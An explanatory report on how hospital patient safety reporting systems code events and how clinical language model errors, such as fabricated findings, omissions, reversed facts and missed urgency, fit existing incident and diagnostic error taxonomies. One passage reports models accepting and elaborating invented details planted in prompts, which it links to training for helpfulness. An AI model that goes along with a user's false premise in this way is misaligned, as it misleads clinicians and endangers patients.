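# Classifying Clinical AI Errors in Patient Safety Reporting Systems

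## How does a patient safety report become a coded record?

Patient safety reporting systems collect accounts of things that went wrong, or nearly did, in medical care. Many hospitals began setting them up around 2000, partly in imitation of aviation, and some countries and US states added central ones. A nurse, doctor or pharmacist who notices a problem fills in a form. Colleagues review it, and in many places a copy goes to a state or national database. These databases hold far more reports than anyone can read, so each report carries codes as well as a written account. The codes come from a taxonomy, an ordered set of defined categories such as falls, medication errors and faulty devices.

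Most of those categories describe failures of people, drugs and equipment. Clinicians now also write notes, summarise records and answer medical questions using language models, which are programs trained on very large amounts of text to produce text. Some of the output is wrong, and a wrong statement can lead to a patient safety event, meaning an occurrence in care that harmed a patient or could have done. The person who reports the event will use the same form as for a fall or a broken pump.

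### From the ward to the database

Suppose a nurse in an English hospital is about to give a patient penicillin. The doctor prescribed it based on an admission note that lists no drug allergies, but the patient's wristband shows a penicillin allergy. The nurse stops, tells the doctor and opens the reporting form. This is a near miss, an event that someone caught before it reached the patient.

England's national database is the Learn from Patient Safety Events service (LFPSE), and NHS England (2026) publishes its questions as a flow chart. The nurse first classifies the event as an incident (which includes near misses), a risk, a poor outcome of uncertain cause, or an example of good care. The nurse then ticks the things that played a part, with choices that include medications, devices, blood, buildings, IT systems or software, and "none of the above". The nurse also describes what happened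 in a free-text box. Further questions cover the time and place, the specialty, the patient's age and sex, the harm, and the point at which someone noticed the problem.

The boxes the nurse ticks determine which questions come next. "Medications" leads to questions about the drug and about what went wrong in prescribing, dispensing or giving it. "IT systems or software" leads to questions about the kind of system, its part in the event, its manufacturer and its version number, and to a request for an email address so that NHS England's digital team can follow up. If the nurse ticks only "medications", as would be natural for a penicillin order, the software questions never appear. If the nurse ticks both, the software questions might still go unanswered, because the follow-up questions were optional in NHS England and NHS Improvement's *LFPSE* (2021), a user guide to the online form.

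Most hospital staff type their reports into their own hospital's risk management software, which automatically copies each record to the national service. Under the previous national system, hospitals uploaded reports in batches, and the median delay between an event and the arrival of its report was 20 days. NHS England's *Quarter 4 2025/26 (January, February, March 2026)* (2026) puts the current median at zero. After the record arrives, the nurse or a reviewer with the right permissions can still change the codes as they learn more.

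People do the work from here on. In the ideal process described by the World Health Organization (WHO), someone assesses the report, someone investigates the causes, the investigators identify weaknesses in the system, and managers act on them. Few hospitals complete all these steps for more than a fraction of their reports. WHO's *Patient Safety Incident Reporting and Learning Systems* (2020) gives the example of a large hospital in the English Midlands that produces 30,000 reports a year, or about 80 a day. If nobody investigates an event in depth, the ticked boxes and free text may be all that a later analyst has. WHO also cautions that a thousand reports in a database may be a thousand people's opinions, each formed within minutes of the event.

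### What the codes are for

Hospitals can use coded records to count incidents, for example to see whether falls went up this year and on which wards. These counts need careful interpretation because studies that WHO cites found that reporting systems pick up only 7–15% of adverse events, which are incidents that harm patients. A rise in reports may reflect more harm or just a greater willingness to report it.

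Codes also let an analyst who finds one unusual case retrieve similar ones, and let a computer send a report to the people who can act on it. England's tick-box list of things involved in an incident exists largely for the second purpose. NHS England says the options identify the records most relevant to partners such as the Medicines and Healthcare products Regulatory Agency (MHRA), which regulates drugs and devices, and bring up the right follow-up questions. It warns against reading them as detailed event types. Reporters chose "none of the above" in most of the 804,066 incidents with an answer to this question between January and March 2026.

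Learning is the purpose of reporting that justifies the others, and it is the hardest to achieve. WHO lists seven uses for reports, from preventing a repeat on the same ward to telling patients and families openly what happened. A large database can bring together rare events that look like one-offs to each hospital that sees them. This matters for new technology because a fault in one version of a program could cause isolated events at different hospitals. But WHO notes that finding new sources of harm takes very active searching of the data. For that, the records must contain information that people can search on.

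A patient safety report can record information as codes or as narrative. The US Agency for Healthcare Research and Quality (AHRQ) sets the standard American reporting fields. According to AHRQ (2024), analysts can sort coded fields and add them up across hospitals. They cannot aggregate narrative, but they need it to understand any single event. A detail that appears only in the narrative will therefore be missing from every table of counts.

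### What happened, why, and how much harm

An incident needs more than one code, since "medication error" doesn't identify the cause and "severe" doesn't identify the event. WHO's *Conceptual Framework for the International Classification for Patient Safety* (2009) separates these kinds of information most clearly, using ten classes. It is still the best model of what a coded record contains, although WHO calls it a framework and not yet a complete classification, and many reporting systems were already using their own categories when it came out.

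WHO's word for a patient safety event is "incident". The incident type, which most other systems call the event type, groups events that share agreed features. There are 13 headings, among them medication, documentation, medical devices, infection, patient accidents and clinical process; none is for software. A contributing factor is a circumstance, action or influence that people think helped to bring the event about or made it more likely, such as poor communication or a badly planned rota. The degree of harm runs from none through mild, moderate and severe to death. The penicillin order might come out like this:

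| Question | WHO class | The penicillin near miss |
|---|---|---|
| What happened? | Incident type | Medication; documentation would also fit |
| Why did it happen? | Contributing factors | A wrong allergy entry; a prescriber who relied on it |
| How much harm did it do? | Patient outcomes | None |
| How did it come to light? | Detection | The nurse checked the wristband |

WHO allows several types for one event, so the same event can be coded as both "medication" and "documentation". The line between type and contributing factor is less clear, because the same incident can be coded differently depending on its outcome. WHO gives the example of a patient on warfarin, a drug that slows clotting, who gets up at night, slips and falls. If the patient is unhurt, the type is a fall. If staff find the patient unrousable on the floor the next morning, the type is likely to become "clinical management",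 which is not one of the 13 headings, and the fall becomes a contributing factor.

Hospitals could likewise code an error in a computer-written note differently. One might code the false allergy entry itself as a documentation event. Another might code a medication event and either list the entry as a contributing factor or leave it out. A count of documentation events would then include only the first hospital's report.

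Jabin (2026), in *Understanding the Limits of Patient Safety Classification Systems*, describes an electronic prescribing system that lets a doctor enter the same drug order twice, a mistake that someone corrects before it does any harm. Depending on the scheme, a coder might call it a medication error, a user's data-entry mistake, a workflow issue or a software design problem. Jabin argues that new categories will not solve this, since any classification has to separate people and software whose actions are closely connected. The argument is persuasive about explaining incidents. It is less damaging for retrieval, because a record with all four codes would turn up in all four searches. Retrieval suffers when the form permits only one code, or when the reporter stops after one.

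England has moved some way towards the more permissive design. The old national system mostly put each event into a single specific type, according to NHS England's *Overview of patient safety event recording systems*, while LFPSE relies more on questions with several possible answers. *Health Information Technology–Related Loss of Central Surveillance Data*, a 2026 case report from a heart intensive care unit, applied five separate frameworks to one failure, which no ward has time to do for each report. The WHO scheme supplied the type, the means of detection, the outcome and the degree of harm, and the other four supplied the analysis of technical and human causes.

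The rules for coding harm, which looks like the simplest of the three to code, give even a dangerous near miss the lowest grade. NHS England's *Policy guidance on recording patient safety events and levels of harm* requires staff to grade the physical and psychological harm that actually occurred, each separately, and not to speculate about what might have happened. The penicillin order is therefore graded "no harm" on both scales, even if the dose could have killed the patient. Of the 739,846 incidents with a physical harm grade in the first quarter of 2026, 64% caused no harm, another 30.2% caused low harm, and about 1% were severe or fatal. Reviewers use the grade to decide what to read first, so they will tend to read reports of a dangerous new fault late if nurses keep catching it.

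NHS England partly remedies this by also asking reporters on the form how concerned they are about the event. In the guidance for that question, as reproduced by the reporting software supplier InPhase (2022), NHS England invites staff to consider whether others may be unaware of the problem. A nurse who suspected something new could flag it there, whatever the harm grade.

### Where the reports go

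Reports nearly always go first to the hospital's own system, and many go no further. In the United States, a hospital may also send reports to a Patient Safety Organization (PSO), a body that receives them under the confidentiality protections of a 2005 federal law. PSOs can collect reports in the Common Formats, AHRQ's standard definitions and data fields, and pass the coded data on to a national network of databases. In 2024, AHRQ had formats in active use for hospitals, nursing homes and community pharmacies, plus one for diagnostic safety that covers all settings. It had no general format for doctors' offices.

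Pennsylvania law requires hospitals to use the state's own reporting system, the largest of its kind in the country. In *Patient Safety in Acute and Ambulatory Care in 2025*, Kepner and Jones (2026) counted 326,672 new reports in a year. The most common event type, at 32.1%, was "Error Related to Procedure/Treatment/Test", a broad category that covers many different failures.

England's LFPSE received 829,300 events of all kinds in the first three months of 2026. Anyone can report to it, including patients, but NHS trusts supplied 93.6% of the incidents and primary care only 0.7%. Device regulators collect reports separately, the MHRA through its Yellow Card scheme and the US Food and Drug Administration in MAUDE, a public database of problems with medical devices.

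England, the Common Formats and Pennsylvania each define "incident" differently, so adding up their incident counts would produce a meaningless number. In England, the term includes near misses. In the Common Formats, an incident must have reached the patient, so the penicillin order would not be one. Pennsylvania uses the word for events that did not injure anyone and calls the others "serious events", which made up 4.0% of its reports in 2025.

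### Where language models enter

A few uses of language models matter most here. An ambient scribe records the conversation between doctor and patient and drafts the clinical note, which the doctor is supposed to check and sign. Summary tools condense a long record into a page, for a discharge letter or for a clinician meeting the patient for the first time. Other tools draft replies to messages patients send through a clinic's website, for a doctor or nurse to edit and send. Decision support tools suggest a likely diagnosis, a suitable test or a dose, either when a clinician asks or unprompted.

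Public chatbots are an unusual case because a person can ask one about chest pain at home, with no clinician nearby and no hospital form for reporting a bad answer. It is doubtful whether the result even counts as a patient safety event under definitions like England's, which refer to harm to people "receiving healthcare".

In the penicillin case, suppose the patient mentioned the allergy aloud, but an ambient scribe drafted the admission note with "no known drug allergies" and the doctor, in a hurry, signed it. Every code in the table above would still be correct: a medication event, a wrong entry in the note, no harm, a nurse's check. None of them would show that the scribe was involved. The nurse saw a signed note and had no particular reason to ask who or what wrote it, so the software box stayed empty, and an analyst searching for scribe errors a year later would miss this report.

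A taxonomy shouldn't be expected to explain such an event in full. The safety researcher Carl Macrae, in a comparison reprinted by WHO, found that other high-risk industries expect less from their categories than health care does. They use categories detailed enough to support basic analysis, action, and retrieval of old reports. By that lower standard, can a system built for human and equipment error record language model failures so that someone can find them later?

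## What errors do clinical language models make, and how do they differ from human error?

The ambient scribe in the penicillin case contradicted its source. Language models also invent findings, leave out important ones, attach facts to the wrong person or date, reason badly from correct facts, build on a user's mistake and fail to flag emergencies. Researchers tend to call several of these errors "hallucinations", but they disagree about which ones. *Medical Hallucination in Foundation Models and Their Impact on Healthcare* (Kim, Jeong and colleagues, 2025) uses the term for any misleading medical content from a model. *A framework to assess clinical safety and hallucination rates of LLMs* (Asgari, Montaña-Brown and colleagues, 2025) uses it only for information that the input doesn't contain. Heydari and Alavi (2026) point out in *Artificial intelligence hallucinations in large language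 models for medical education and healthcare* that without an agreed definition, it is hard to compare studies or say how common the problem is. The word "fabrication" is narrower and means only a statement that no source supports.

### Why a fluent sentence can be false

A language model generates text by repeatedly calculating a probability for every possible next word or part of a word and adding one of the likely ones. Developers set these probabilities by training the model on a huge body of text, then training it further to favour answers that people rate as helpful and correct. The model gets a lot of medicine right because true statements are common in medical writing. But it calculates which words fit the text so far, so a patient's allergy affects the answer only if it is in the input and shifts the probabilities enough to change the words chosen.

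In the training text, some entry nearly always follows the heading "Allergies", and very often it is "no known drug allergies". A model drafting a note from a recorded visit may therefore write that phrase even when the patient mentioned a penicillin allergy. This can happen if the recording caught the remark only faintly, or if the patient made it half an hour earlier in the middle of a story about something else.

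Clinical notes have a flat, definite style, and language models use it for true and invented findings alike, so a reader can't tell them apart by the wording. A junior doctor who is unsure about a heart murmur will often put a question mark in front of it. Models also hedge, but largely where hedges are common in medical writing, which only partly matches where the model is likely to be wrong. Heydari and Alavi write that nobody fully understands the mechanisms behind these errors.

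Asking the same question several times is a slightly better test than tone. Wind, Nguyen and colleagues (*Safety and accuracy diverge across deployment conditions in clinical large language models*, 2026) put 200 multiple-choice radiology questions to 34 freely downloadable models and measured how consistently each chose the same option. On a scale where 100 means the same choice every time, correct answers averaged 94.9. Wrong answers that could lead to real harm averaged 87.8, so a doctor who repeated the question to check one of these answers would usually get the same answer again.

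The information in the input made a much bigger difference. When each question came with a clinician's short explanation, average accuracy rose from 73.5% to 94.1%, and high-risk errors fell from 12.0% to 2.6%. Hospitals could not supply such explanations in practice, because the clinicians who wrote them already knew the right answers. Automatic searches of a radiology reference site, which a hospital could use, raised accuracy only to 76–78%.

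### Invented, missing and reversed facts

When a model fabricates information, it is often filling a gap in a note. A standard note has a place for the pulse, the examination and the follow-up plan, and a model can produce a plausible entry for each even if nobody mentioned it. In one of Kim and colleagues' tests, a model wrongly listed an irregular pulse among a patient's emergency department findings. *Generative large language models in the clinical management of Alzheimer’s disease*, a review of 11 studies, describes one in which GPT-4 made up three scores on a standard memory test and LLaMA-2 made up 27.

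Recent models still have trouble recognizing when a patient record lacks the information needed to answer a question. *CliniCARE-Bench* (2026) tested 16 models on such questions, and all of them scored lower than on questions where the answer was yes. Claude Opus 5 scored 0.762 on the yes questions and 0.667 on those with missing information, while Kimi-K2.7-Code scored 0.738 and 0.353.

Omissions have several causes, and the model is responsible for only some of them. A doctor may press on a patient's abdomen without saying the finding aloud, so the recording doesn't capture it. The surrounding software may pass the model only part of the record. Bodanki and colleagues studied Epic IP Insights, a chart summary tool, in a group of seven hospitals. According to Yesil Science's *Hospital AI Tool Hallucinates Twelve Percent of Time* (2026), the tool's summaries drew on a mean of 5.8% of the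 available notes. Hospital notes repeat each other a great deal, so a good summary might not need most of them. The model may also drop a fact from its input while condensing.

A summary leaves out most of its source, so an omission is an error only if the reader needed the missing fact. In Asgari and colleagues' study, doctors graded the omission of smoking history as major in a note about a patient with chest pain, but the omission of smoking status as minor for a patient with asthma.

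Omissions are harder to catch than false statements. *Knowledge Graph-Augmented Ambient AI for Clinical Note Generation* (2026) explains that a clinician can see a wrong sentence and delete it, but has to reconstruct the consultation from memory to notice a missing one. Automatic checkers also miss omissions more often. In *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence*, Fox, Markham and colleagues (2026) made 500 pairs of notes, each pairing a clean note with one containing a single error, and tested whether language models would give the flawed note a lower score. On a measure where 0.5 is chance, eight checking methods scored between 0.79 and 0.94 when the error was something added or altered, and between 0.50 and 0.63 when it was an omission.

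When a model's summary contradicts its source, the difference is often one small word. "Chest pain" and "no chest pain" are both ordinary phrases, so a reader has to check the source to know which is right. Wael Salloum, a co-founder of a clinical AI company, told MDedge that older models had written "no known drug allergies" in record summaries for patients who had them. Models also make errors about which side of the body is affected. *Comparing performance of seven fine-tuned open-source large language models* looked at small models that summarised reports of clot removal after a stroke. Nearly 45% of their hallucinations gave the wrong side for the blood vessel, and one summary recorded a successful procedure as a failure.

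Speech is also hard to document because people change their minds aloud. *One note in three* (2026), an audit of three commercial AI scribes, includes a consultation in which the clinician explicitly took back a treatment. Two of the products recorded it as care the patient had received. Every word describing the treatment was in the recording, so a search of the transcript would have seemed to confirm their notes.

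Wrong attribution also puts a real fact in the wrong place. If a husband mentions his heart attack during his wife's appointment and the software attributes his words to her, the heart attack can end up in her history. The same can happen when someone has filed one patient's letter in another's record, because a summary tool normally treats everything in a record as being about the same patient.

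Language models get dates wrong partly because records contain many relative dates, such as "day 3" or "last Tuesday". Even experts can find these hard to check. In *Automated Brief Hospital Course Summarization in Cardiac Surgery*, 15 surgeons scored AI summaries of hospital stays. Of the 17 lowest marks for correctness, 14 went to cases where the number of days since the operation at first looked wrong.

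### Right facts, wrong answer

A model can also report the facts correctly and draw the wrong conclusion. In *Development and Clinical Evaluation of a Large Language Model–Based System*, a model rewrote 60 heart scan reports in plain language for patients. Reviewers found one hallucination, in which the model inferred that a patient needed a pacemaker from an isolated abnormality in the heart's electrical conduction. The model probably made this error because conduction faults and pacemakers often appear together in medical writing, while it is harder to work out when a fault calls for a pacemaker. According to Heydari and Alavi, Kim and colleagues attributed more than 64% of hallucinations to faulty reasoning rather than gaps in knowledge in a later version of their study.

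Some errors start with false information in the user's prompt. For a 2025 paper, researchers at Mount Sinai, a New York health system, wrote 300 short case descriptions, planted one invented detail in each (a laboratory test, a physical sign or a disease that doesn't exist) and gave them to six models. According to the software vendor Respan (2026), the hallucination rate was 65.9%, or 44.2% with a one-line instruction meant to prevent the problem. Models generate text that fits the prompt, including any false detail, and a model trained to be helpful will tend to explain the detail instead of questioning it.

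This is a harsh test, since doctors rarely ask about diseases that don't exist. But they do misread results and misremember drug names, and a model may be even more likely to accept an error when it appears in a well-written document. In February 2026, Eyal Klang of Mount Sinai told HIT Consultant (2026) that current systems "can treat confident medical language as true by default". A tool that summarises a discharge letter may therefore repeat a mistake in it.

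Missed urgency is the hardest of these failures to find in a text, because every sentence may be true. For example, a patient might write to a clinic about heartburn and mention, near the end, that it comes with sweating and an ache in the left arm. A draft reply that gives sound advice on antacids and offers an appointment next week contains no false statement, but the patient may be having a heart attack. The most common explanation of a symptom is usually harmless, and language models produce common explanations most easily.

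Researchers have measured this failure less directly than the others. *KlinikeBench* (2026) tested 31 models on 333 clinical tasks. To fully pass a task, a model had to reach the right diagnosis, include all the necessary actions and ask all the questions that a clinician must ask. Claude Opus 5 reached the right diagnosis in 90.7% of tasks and fully passed 29.4%. GPT-6 Astra's figures were 87.4% and 24.3%. A model can miss an emergency by failing to ask a question, though many of these failures may have had nothing to do with urgency.

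*Japanese Stroke LLM Evaluation* (2026), a test of conversations about stroke, counted "critical mistakes" separately from hallucinations, and some models made one kind of error without the other. DeepSeek-V4-Pro made one critical mistake and no hallucinations, while OpenAI's older o3 model produced nine hallucinations and no critical mistakes.

### How often it happens

The best-known error rates come from a study that Asgari and colleagues ran while improving their own note-writing product and published in *npj Digital Medicine* in May 2025. They produced 450 notes by running 18 experiments on 25 transcripts of mock primary care consultations. Nearly all the experiments tested different instructions to GPT-4. Two doctors from a group of 50 checked each note line by line for sentences the transcript didn't support and for relevant transcript sentences missing from the note. A senior clinician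 settled disagreements. The study classed an error as major if it could change the patient's diagnosis or treatment when left uncorrected.

The reviewers found hallucinations in 191 of 12,999 note sentences, or 1.47%. These included 82 fabrications, 56 negations (a yes turned into a no, or the reverse), 33 errors of context and 20 errors about causes. They found omissions in 1,712 of 49,590 transcript sentences, or 3.45%. The two percentages are not directly comparable, though people often quote them side by side, because the transcripts are much longer than the notes. The notes averaged about 0.4 hallucinations and 3.8 omissions each.

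Omissions caused more of the serious mistakes in the notes Asgari and colleagues studied, which contained 286 major omissions and 84 major hallucinations. They stress that hallucinations were the more dangerous type, because 44% of them were major compared with 16.7% of omissions. A single hallucination was therefore more likely to be serious, but omissions were much more common.

Kim and colleagues' study is broader, but its numbers are harder to use. They ran general and medical models through a hallucination benchmark, had physicians annotate model answers about published cases from the *New England Journal of Medicine*, and surveyed clinicians in several countries. Prompting a model to reason in steps reduced hallucinations, as did letting it search for information. Citing the later version of the study, Heydari and Alavi report that Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 97.9% and MedGemma, a specialist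 medical model, 61.9%, and that 91.8% of the physicians surveyed had encountered AI hallucinations. The survey figure doesn't measure how often a model's answers are wrong. The case analysis used only 20 cases, the annotators agreed only moderately well, and newer models have since replaced all those tested.

The seven-hospital study of Epic IP Insights produced a much higher number. Bodanki and colleagues split 671 summaries into 40,452 short factual statements, and an automatic detector flagged 11.79% of the statements, or about seven of the roughly 60 in an average summary. Yesil Science reported in its headline that the tool hallucinates 12% of the time, which readers could mistake for one bad summary in eight.

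If the detector was right, that makes the result worse than the headline suggests. Physicians checked its verdicts on the 295 statements in five summaries and agreed with 96.95%, which leaves about nine disagreements. If all of these were in the same direction, the true rate could be closer to 9% or 15%, and five summaries are a small sample. Yesil Science describes all the flagged statements as fabricated, but some may have been wrong dates or overstatements of something real, which an investigator would want to code differently.

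Other studies count whole documents. Kornblith (2025), in *Evaluating large language models for drafting emergency department encounter summaries*, examined GPT-4 summaries of 100 real emergency visits. *Comparative quality, readability, and factual reliability of four publicly accessible chatbot systems* checked 432 chatbot answers about heart failure. Park, Chen and Dettmers (2026), in *Synthetic Hospital*, wrote records for 1,268 fictional patients so they would know exactly what each summary should contain. Physicians could barely tell these records from real ones.

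| Source | System | What it counted | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Asgari and colleagues | GPT-4, 2023 version | Sentences | Hallucination in 1.47% of note sentences; 3.45% of transcript sentences omitted |
| Kornblith | GPT-4 | Summaries | Hallucination in 42%, omission in 47%, inaccuracy in 10% |
| Yesil Science | Epic IP Insights | Short factual statements | 11.79% flagged by a detector |
| *One note in three* | Three commercial scribes | Notes | Omission in 15.4% |
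| *Comparative quality, readability, and factual reliability of four publicly accessible chatbot systems* | ChatGPT, Copilot, DeepSeek, Perplexity | Answers | Hallucination in 9.3% |
| Park and colleagues | Ten models | Relevant findings in a chart | Best model missed roughly half |

*MEDAI-LLM-SUMM*, a reporting checklist for studies of medical summaries written by language models, cites published hallucination rates from 1.47% to 61.6%. Much of the spread comes from whether studies count errors per sentence or per note. Asgari and colleagues found 191 hallucinations, a rate of 1.47% per sentence. If no note contained more than one, they affected 42% of the notes, the same as Kornblith's figure for summaries. Rates of 1.47% and 42% could therefore describe equally reliable software.

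How errors are found also affects the results. *One note in three* began with 13,678 candidate errors in 565 notes, discarded the unimportant ones, and had two AI models try to refute the rest, which left 618. Omissions made up 23.1% of these, compared with 54–86% in other published audits, and the paper argues that differences in counting method alone could produce a gap of that size. Fox and colleagues found that AI checkers are poor at spotting omissions, so an audit that relies on such checkers may well undercount omissions.

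Newer models seem to fabricate less in short exchanges. In *Japanese Stroke LLM Evaluation*, the four models tested in June 2026 (Claude Fable 5, Claude Opus 4.7, GPT-5.5 and GLM-5.1) made none of the errors the study counted. Every model from October 2025 made at least one, and GPT-5 had two hallucinations. Long records remain difficult. The best model in Park and colleagues' test scored 0.73 out of 1 at rebuilding a patient's list of diagnoses, level with the average of seven physicians, while the best physician scored 0.89.

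### Are these errors new?

Most individual model errors have a human counterpart. Doctors write "left" for "right", forget to record things, and put notes in the wrong chart. For comparison, Asgari and colleagues cite an earlier study that found an average of one error and four omissions per human-written note. GPT-4 did no worse, with 0.4 errors and 3.8 omissions per note, although different reviewers counted them. Fox and colleagues could not use clinicians' reference notes as an answer key because the notes differed too much from the transcripts of the same consultations.

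People also fabricate information, though fabrication seems the most likely of the models' errors to be a new kind. A doctor who writes up ten patients at the end of a clinic may sincerely remember listening to a patient's chest when they didn't. Psychologists use "confabulation" for false memories that fill a gap without any intention to deceive, and some researchers prefer the word to "hallucination" for AI output. Kim and colleagues describe hallucinations and clinicians' cognitive biases, such as overlooking symptoms that don't fit a diagnosis, as having different origins but similar outcomes.

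Copied-forward notes cause another error similar to fabrication. Clinicians often paste yesterday's note into today's and edit it, so "lungs clear" can remain in the chart after pneumonia begins, and nothing in the wording shows that it is out of date. An investigator can trace the copied sentence to the earlier note, but a fabricated finding has no earlier note. A doctor asked about a sentence may remember why they wrote it or admit to a guess, whereas a model's answer is more generated text and not a reliable account of how the sentence got there. Once a fabrication is in the record, people can copy it forward and other summary tools can repeat it.

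Direct comparisons of quality have had mixed results. According to Becker's Hospital Review's *How NYU Langone is combating ‘automation bias’*, residents in a trial covering 100 hospital admissions edited AI-drafted summaries less than physician-written ones, yet senior doctors found more inaccuracies in the AI drafts. In *Physician- versus Large Language Model-Generated Clinical Summaries in the Emergency Department*, reviewers compared one-line summaries without knowing whether a physician or a model had written them. They preferred the model's version in 50.5% of cases and the physician's in 38.4%, and the model did better on accuracy and completeness. A one-line summary is much easier to write than an account of a whole hospital stay, which may explain some of the difference.

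The case that model errors are new is stronger for patterns across many patients. A tired doctor makes scattered mistakes, and a misinformed doctor repeats the same mistake with their own patients, but a model can repeat a mistake wherever the product is used. IdemLabs' *Activated Not Audited* (2026), a vendor's paper, says that clinicians run Epic's chart summary feature more than 16 million times a month. At that volume, a fault in one of every 10,000 summaries would occur about 1,600 times a month, spread across many hospitals.

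Buying a different product might not help, because many models can fail on the same question. On the 15 most dangerous questions in Wind and colleagues' test, between 18 and 33 of the 34 models gave a high-risk wrong answer. Faulty infusion pumps, misprinted dosing charts and software bugs also cause repeated errors, so this repetition is new only in comparison with individual human error.

A model's error may not recur when someone tries to reproduce it, unlike an ordinary software bug. Most systems choose among likely words partly at random, so the same request can produce different text. The Epic IP Insights study compared 385 pairs of summaries in which the tool had generated the second to replace the first. Only 32.7% of the pairs had identical wording, and 37.9% had the same meaning. Changes in the record between the two runs could explain some of the differences.

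Two doctors will also write different notes about the same patient. Nobody expects to test a doctor by having them repeat the consultation, but investigators do test software by running it again. With a language model, a correct second summary would not show that the first was correct. Developers can reduce the variation, as Asgari and colleagues did by setting GPT-4's "temperature", which controls randomness, to zero. A hospital that buys a finished product may not have access to that setting.

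Finally, the software can change without its users noticing. A newer model is usually better overall but can be worse in some respects. When the Mount Sinai team repeated its test with planted details, Respan reports, GPT-5 had a hallucination rate of 65%, compared with 53% for the older GPT-4o. A supplier can also change the instructions without changing the model. Asgari and colleagues tried having GPT-4 list the facts in a transcript before writing the note. Major hallucinations in the same 25 consultations rose to 25, from 4 with an earlier set of instructions. The researchers were counting errors, so they saw the increase and dropped the idea. A doctor using a commercial scribe might not notice a similar change, because the product name and screen could stay the same.

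## Can diagnostic error taxonomies classify an invented clinical finding?

A patient arrives at an emergency department short of breath. The doctor opens an AI summary of the patient's record, which lists a pulmonary embolism (a blood clot in the arteries of the lungs) from three years ago. The patient never had one, and nothing in the record mentions one. People who have had one embolism are more likely to have another, so the doctor orders a CT scan of the lung arteries. It shows no clot. The patient has heart failure, and a day passes before anyone orders the heart ultrasound that reveals it.

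Researchers built taxonomies of diagnostic error to sort doctors' missed, late and wrong diagnoses, and this constructed case is a fair test of them. Some taxonomies record where in the diagnostic process something failed, and these can easily classify the invented embolism. Others record why it failed, and these fit a language model much less well because most of their codes describe a person's faulty reasoning.

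### Was it a diagnostic error?

The US National Academies' *Improving Diagnosis in Health Care* (2015) defines a diagnostic error as a failure to establish "an accurate and timely explanation of the patient's health problem(s)", or a failure to communicate that explanation to the patient. Its committee deliberately judged the result from the patient's side, so the definition applies regardless of who or what failed. The patient with heart failure waited a day for the right explanation, which counts as an error if a day was too long. The committee set no time limits because they depend on the disease.

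If the doctor had noticed the patient's swollen ankles and changed course within the hour, the committee would call the case a near miss, meaning a failure in the diagnostic process that doesn't end in a diagnostic error. The usual definition wouldn't cover it, because the patient would already have had an unnecessary scan.

A newer definition is harder to apply. In 2010 neither Pennsylvania's reporting system nor the Common Formats had a category for diagnostic error. AHRQ has since added a format for "diagnostic safety events". *Two decades of diagnostic safety research* (Khan, Bradford and colleagues, 2025) compares its definition with the older ones. A delayed or wrong diagnosis qualifies only if someone missed an opportunity to get it right, given the information that existed at the time. In the embolism case, the full record and the doctor's screen gave different information. A reviewer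 who goes by the record will find a missed opportunity, because it contained no embolism, while one who goes by the screen may decide that the doctor acted sensibly and that there was no event to report.

### Where did the process fail?

The best-known tool for locating a diagnostic failure is the DEER taxonomy, named after the Diagnostic Error Evaluation and Research project. In *Diagnostic Error in Medicine*, Schiff, Hasan and colleagues (2009) applied it to errors that physicians had committed or seen. They asked clinicians for up to three cases each, received 669 from 310 respondents, and kept 583 after excluding those that were unclear or involved only a medication error. Pulmonary embolism was one of the two most commonly missed diagnoses.

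A coder using DEER first picks one of seven stages: access to care, history, physical examination, tests, assessment, referral or follow-up. The coder then picks what went wrong at that stage. At least four codes fit the embolism case:

| DEER code | What it covers | In the embolism case |
|---|---|---|
| 2B | History: inaccurate or misinterpreted | The summary lists an embolism that never happened |
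| 5C | Assessment: too much weight on a competing diagnosis | The doctor favours a clot over heart failure |
| 4D | Tests: wrong test ordered | The CT scan of the lung arteries |
| 4A | Tests: needed test not ordered, or ordered late | The heart ultrasound waits a day |

Schiff and colleagues gave each case a primary code for the step that contributed most, and secondary or tertiary codes for the rest. The false history looks like the primary failure here because everything else followed from it, but another coder could reasonably choose the code for a wrong test, 4D. When two of the investigators independently coded about 60 cases, their agreement on the stage had a kappa of 0.58, where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement. Tests accounted for 44% of the errors in the study and history for 10%. A case with 4D as its primary code would therefore join a large and varied group,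 and anyone who counted only primary codes would miss the false history.

Code 2B covers the invented embolism because it applies to any inaccurate history, whether the patient misremembered, the doctor misheard or a program made something up. It therefore doesn't distinguish between these causes. Schiff and colleagues assigned 2B to a missed appendicitis in which the patient couldn't give a clear account, so a search for 2B would return that case alongside the embolism. In another of their cases, a physician blamed a "computer system change" for a delayed lung cancer diagnosis. They coded it 4I, late reporting of a result to the clinician, which doesn't mention the computer.

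Code 2B would also group different AI errors together. The summary tool might have misread an old scan report that ruled out an embolism, or taken the embolism from another patient's misfiled letter. DEER has a code for mixing up two patients' blood samples but none for mixing up their histories. If the summary had left out a real embolism, the nearest code would be 2A, a failure to elicit important history. That would be misleading, because someone had elicited the history and written it down.

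Categories can be added to DEER fairly easily, and researchers did so during the pandemic. The reviewers in *Prevalence and Causes of Diagnostic Errors in Hospitalized Patients* looked for process faults related to COVID-19, such as a delay in recognising an urgent condition because staff were keeping their distance. They found these faults in 29.5% of patients with a diagnostic error and 9.2% of those without. A code for "inaccurate history, supplied by AI software" could similarly record faults related to summary tools. A coder would need to know that the false statement came from the summary, but not how the model produced it.

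The bigger obstacle is that few hospitals use DEER routinely. Khan and colleagues write that such tools remain largely in research and academic settings, because reviewing charts takes time and diagnostic skill. In *Incidence, contributing factors, and predictors of diagnostic errors in medical inpatients*, for example, two experienced internists trained on the tools and then read each patient's notes, tests and letters in order, which a nurse filling in an incident form can't do.

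### Why did it fail?

*Diagnostic Error in Internal Medicine* (Graber, Franklin and Gordon, 2005) sorted the causes of 100 cases of diagnostic error into three groups, using records and, where possible, interviews with the clinicians. "No-fault" causes include unusual forms of a disease and patients who give misleading information. System-related causes include poor communication, inefficient procedures and faulty equipment. Cognitive causes include gaps in knowledge, poor data gathering and failure to put the facts together. System factors contributed to 65 of the cases and cognitive factors to 74, and many cases involved both.

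If the patient had wrongly reported a past embolism, the false history would be a no-fault cause. When hospital software supplies the same false history, "system-related" is the better label, because the hospital chose the software and can change or remove it. This classification is workable, but it groups an invented diagnosis with equipment failures such as a broken scanner.

If a junior doctor had written the summary, a reviewer would probably call the false embolism a cognitive error instead, even though the sentence, the reader and the unnecessary scan were the same. A hospital that moved its summary writing from junior doctors to software could therefore see cognitive errors fall and system errors rise, with no change in the number of false statements. Anyone comparing the counts before and after would need to know about the switch.

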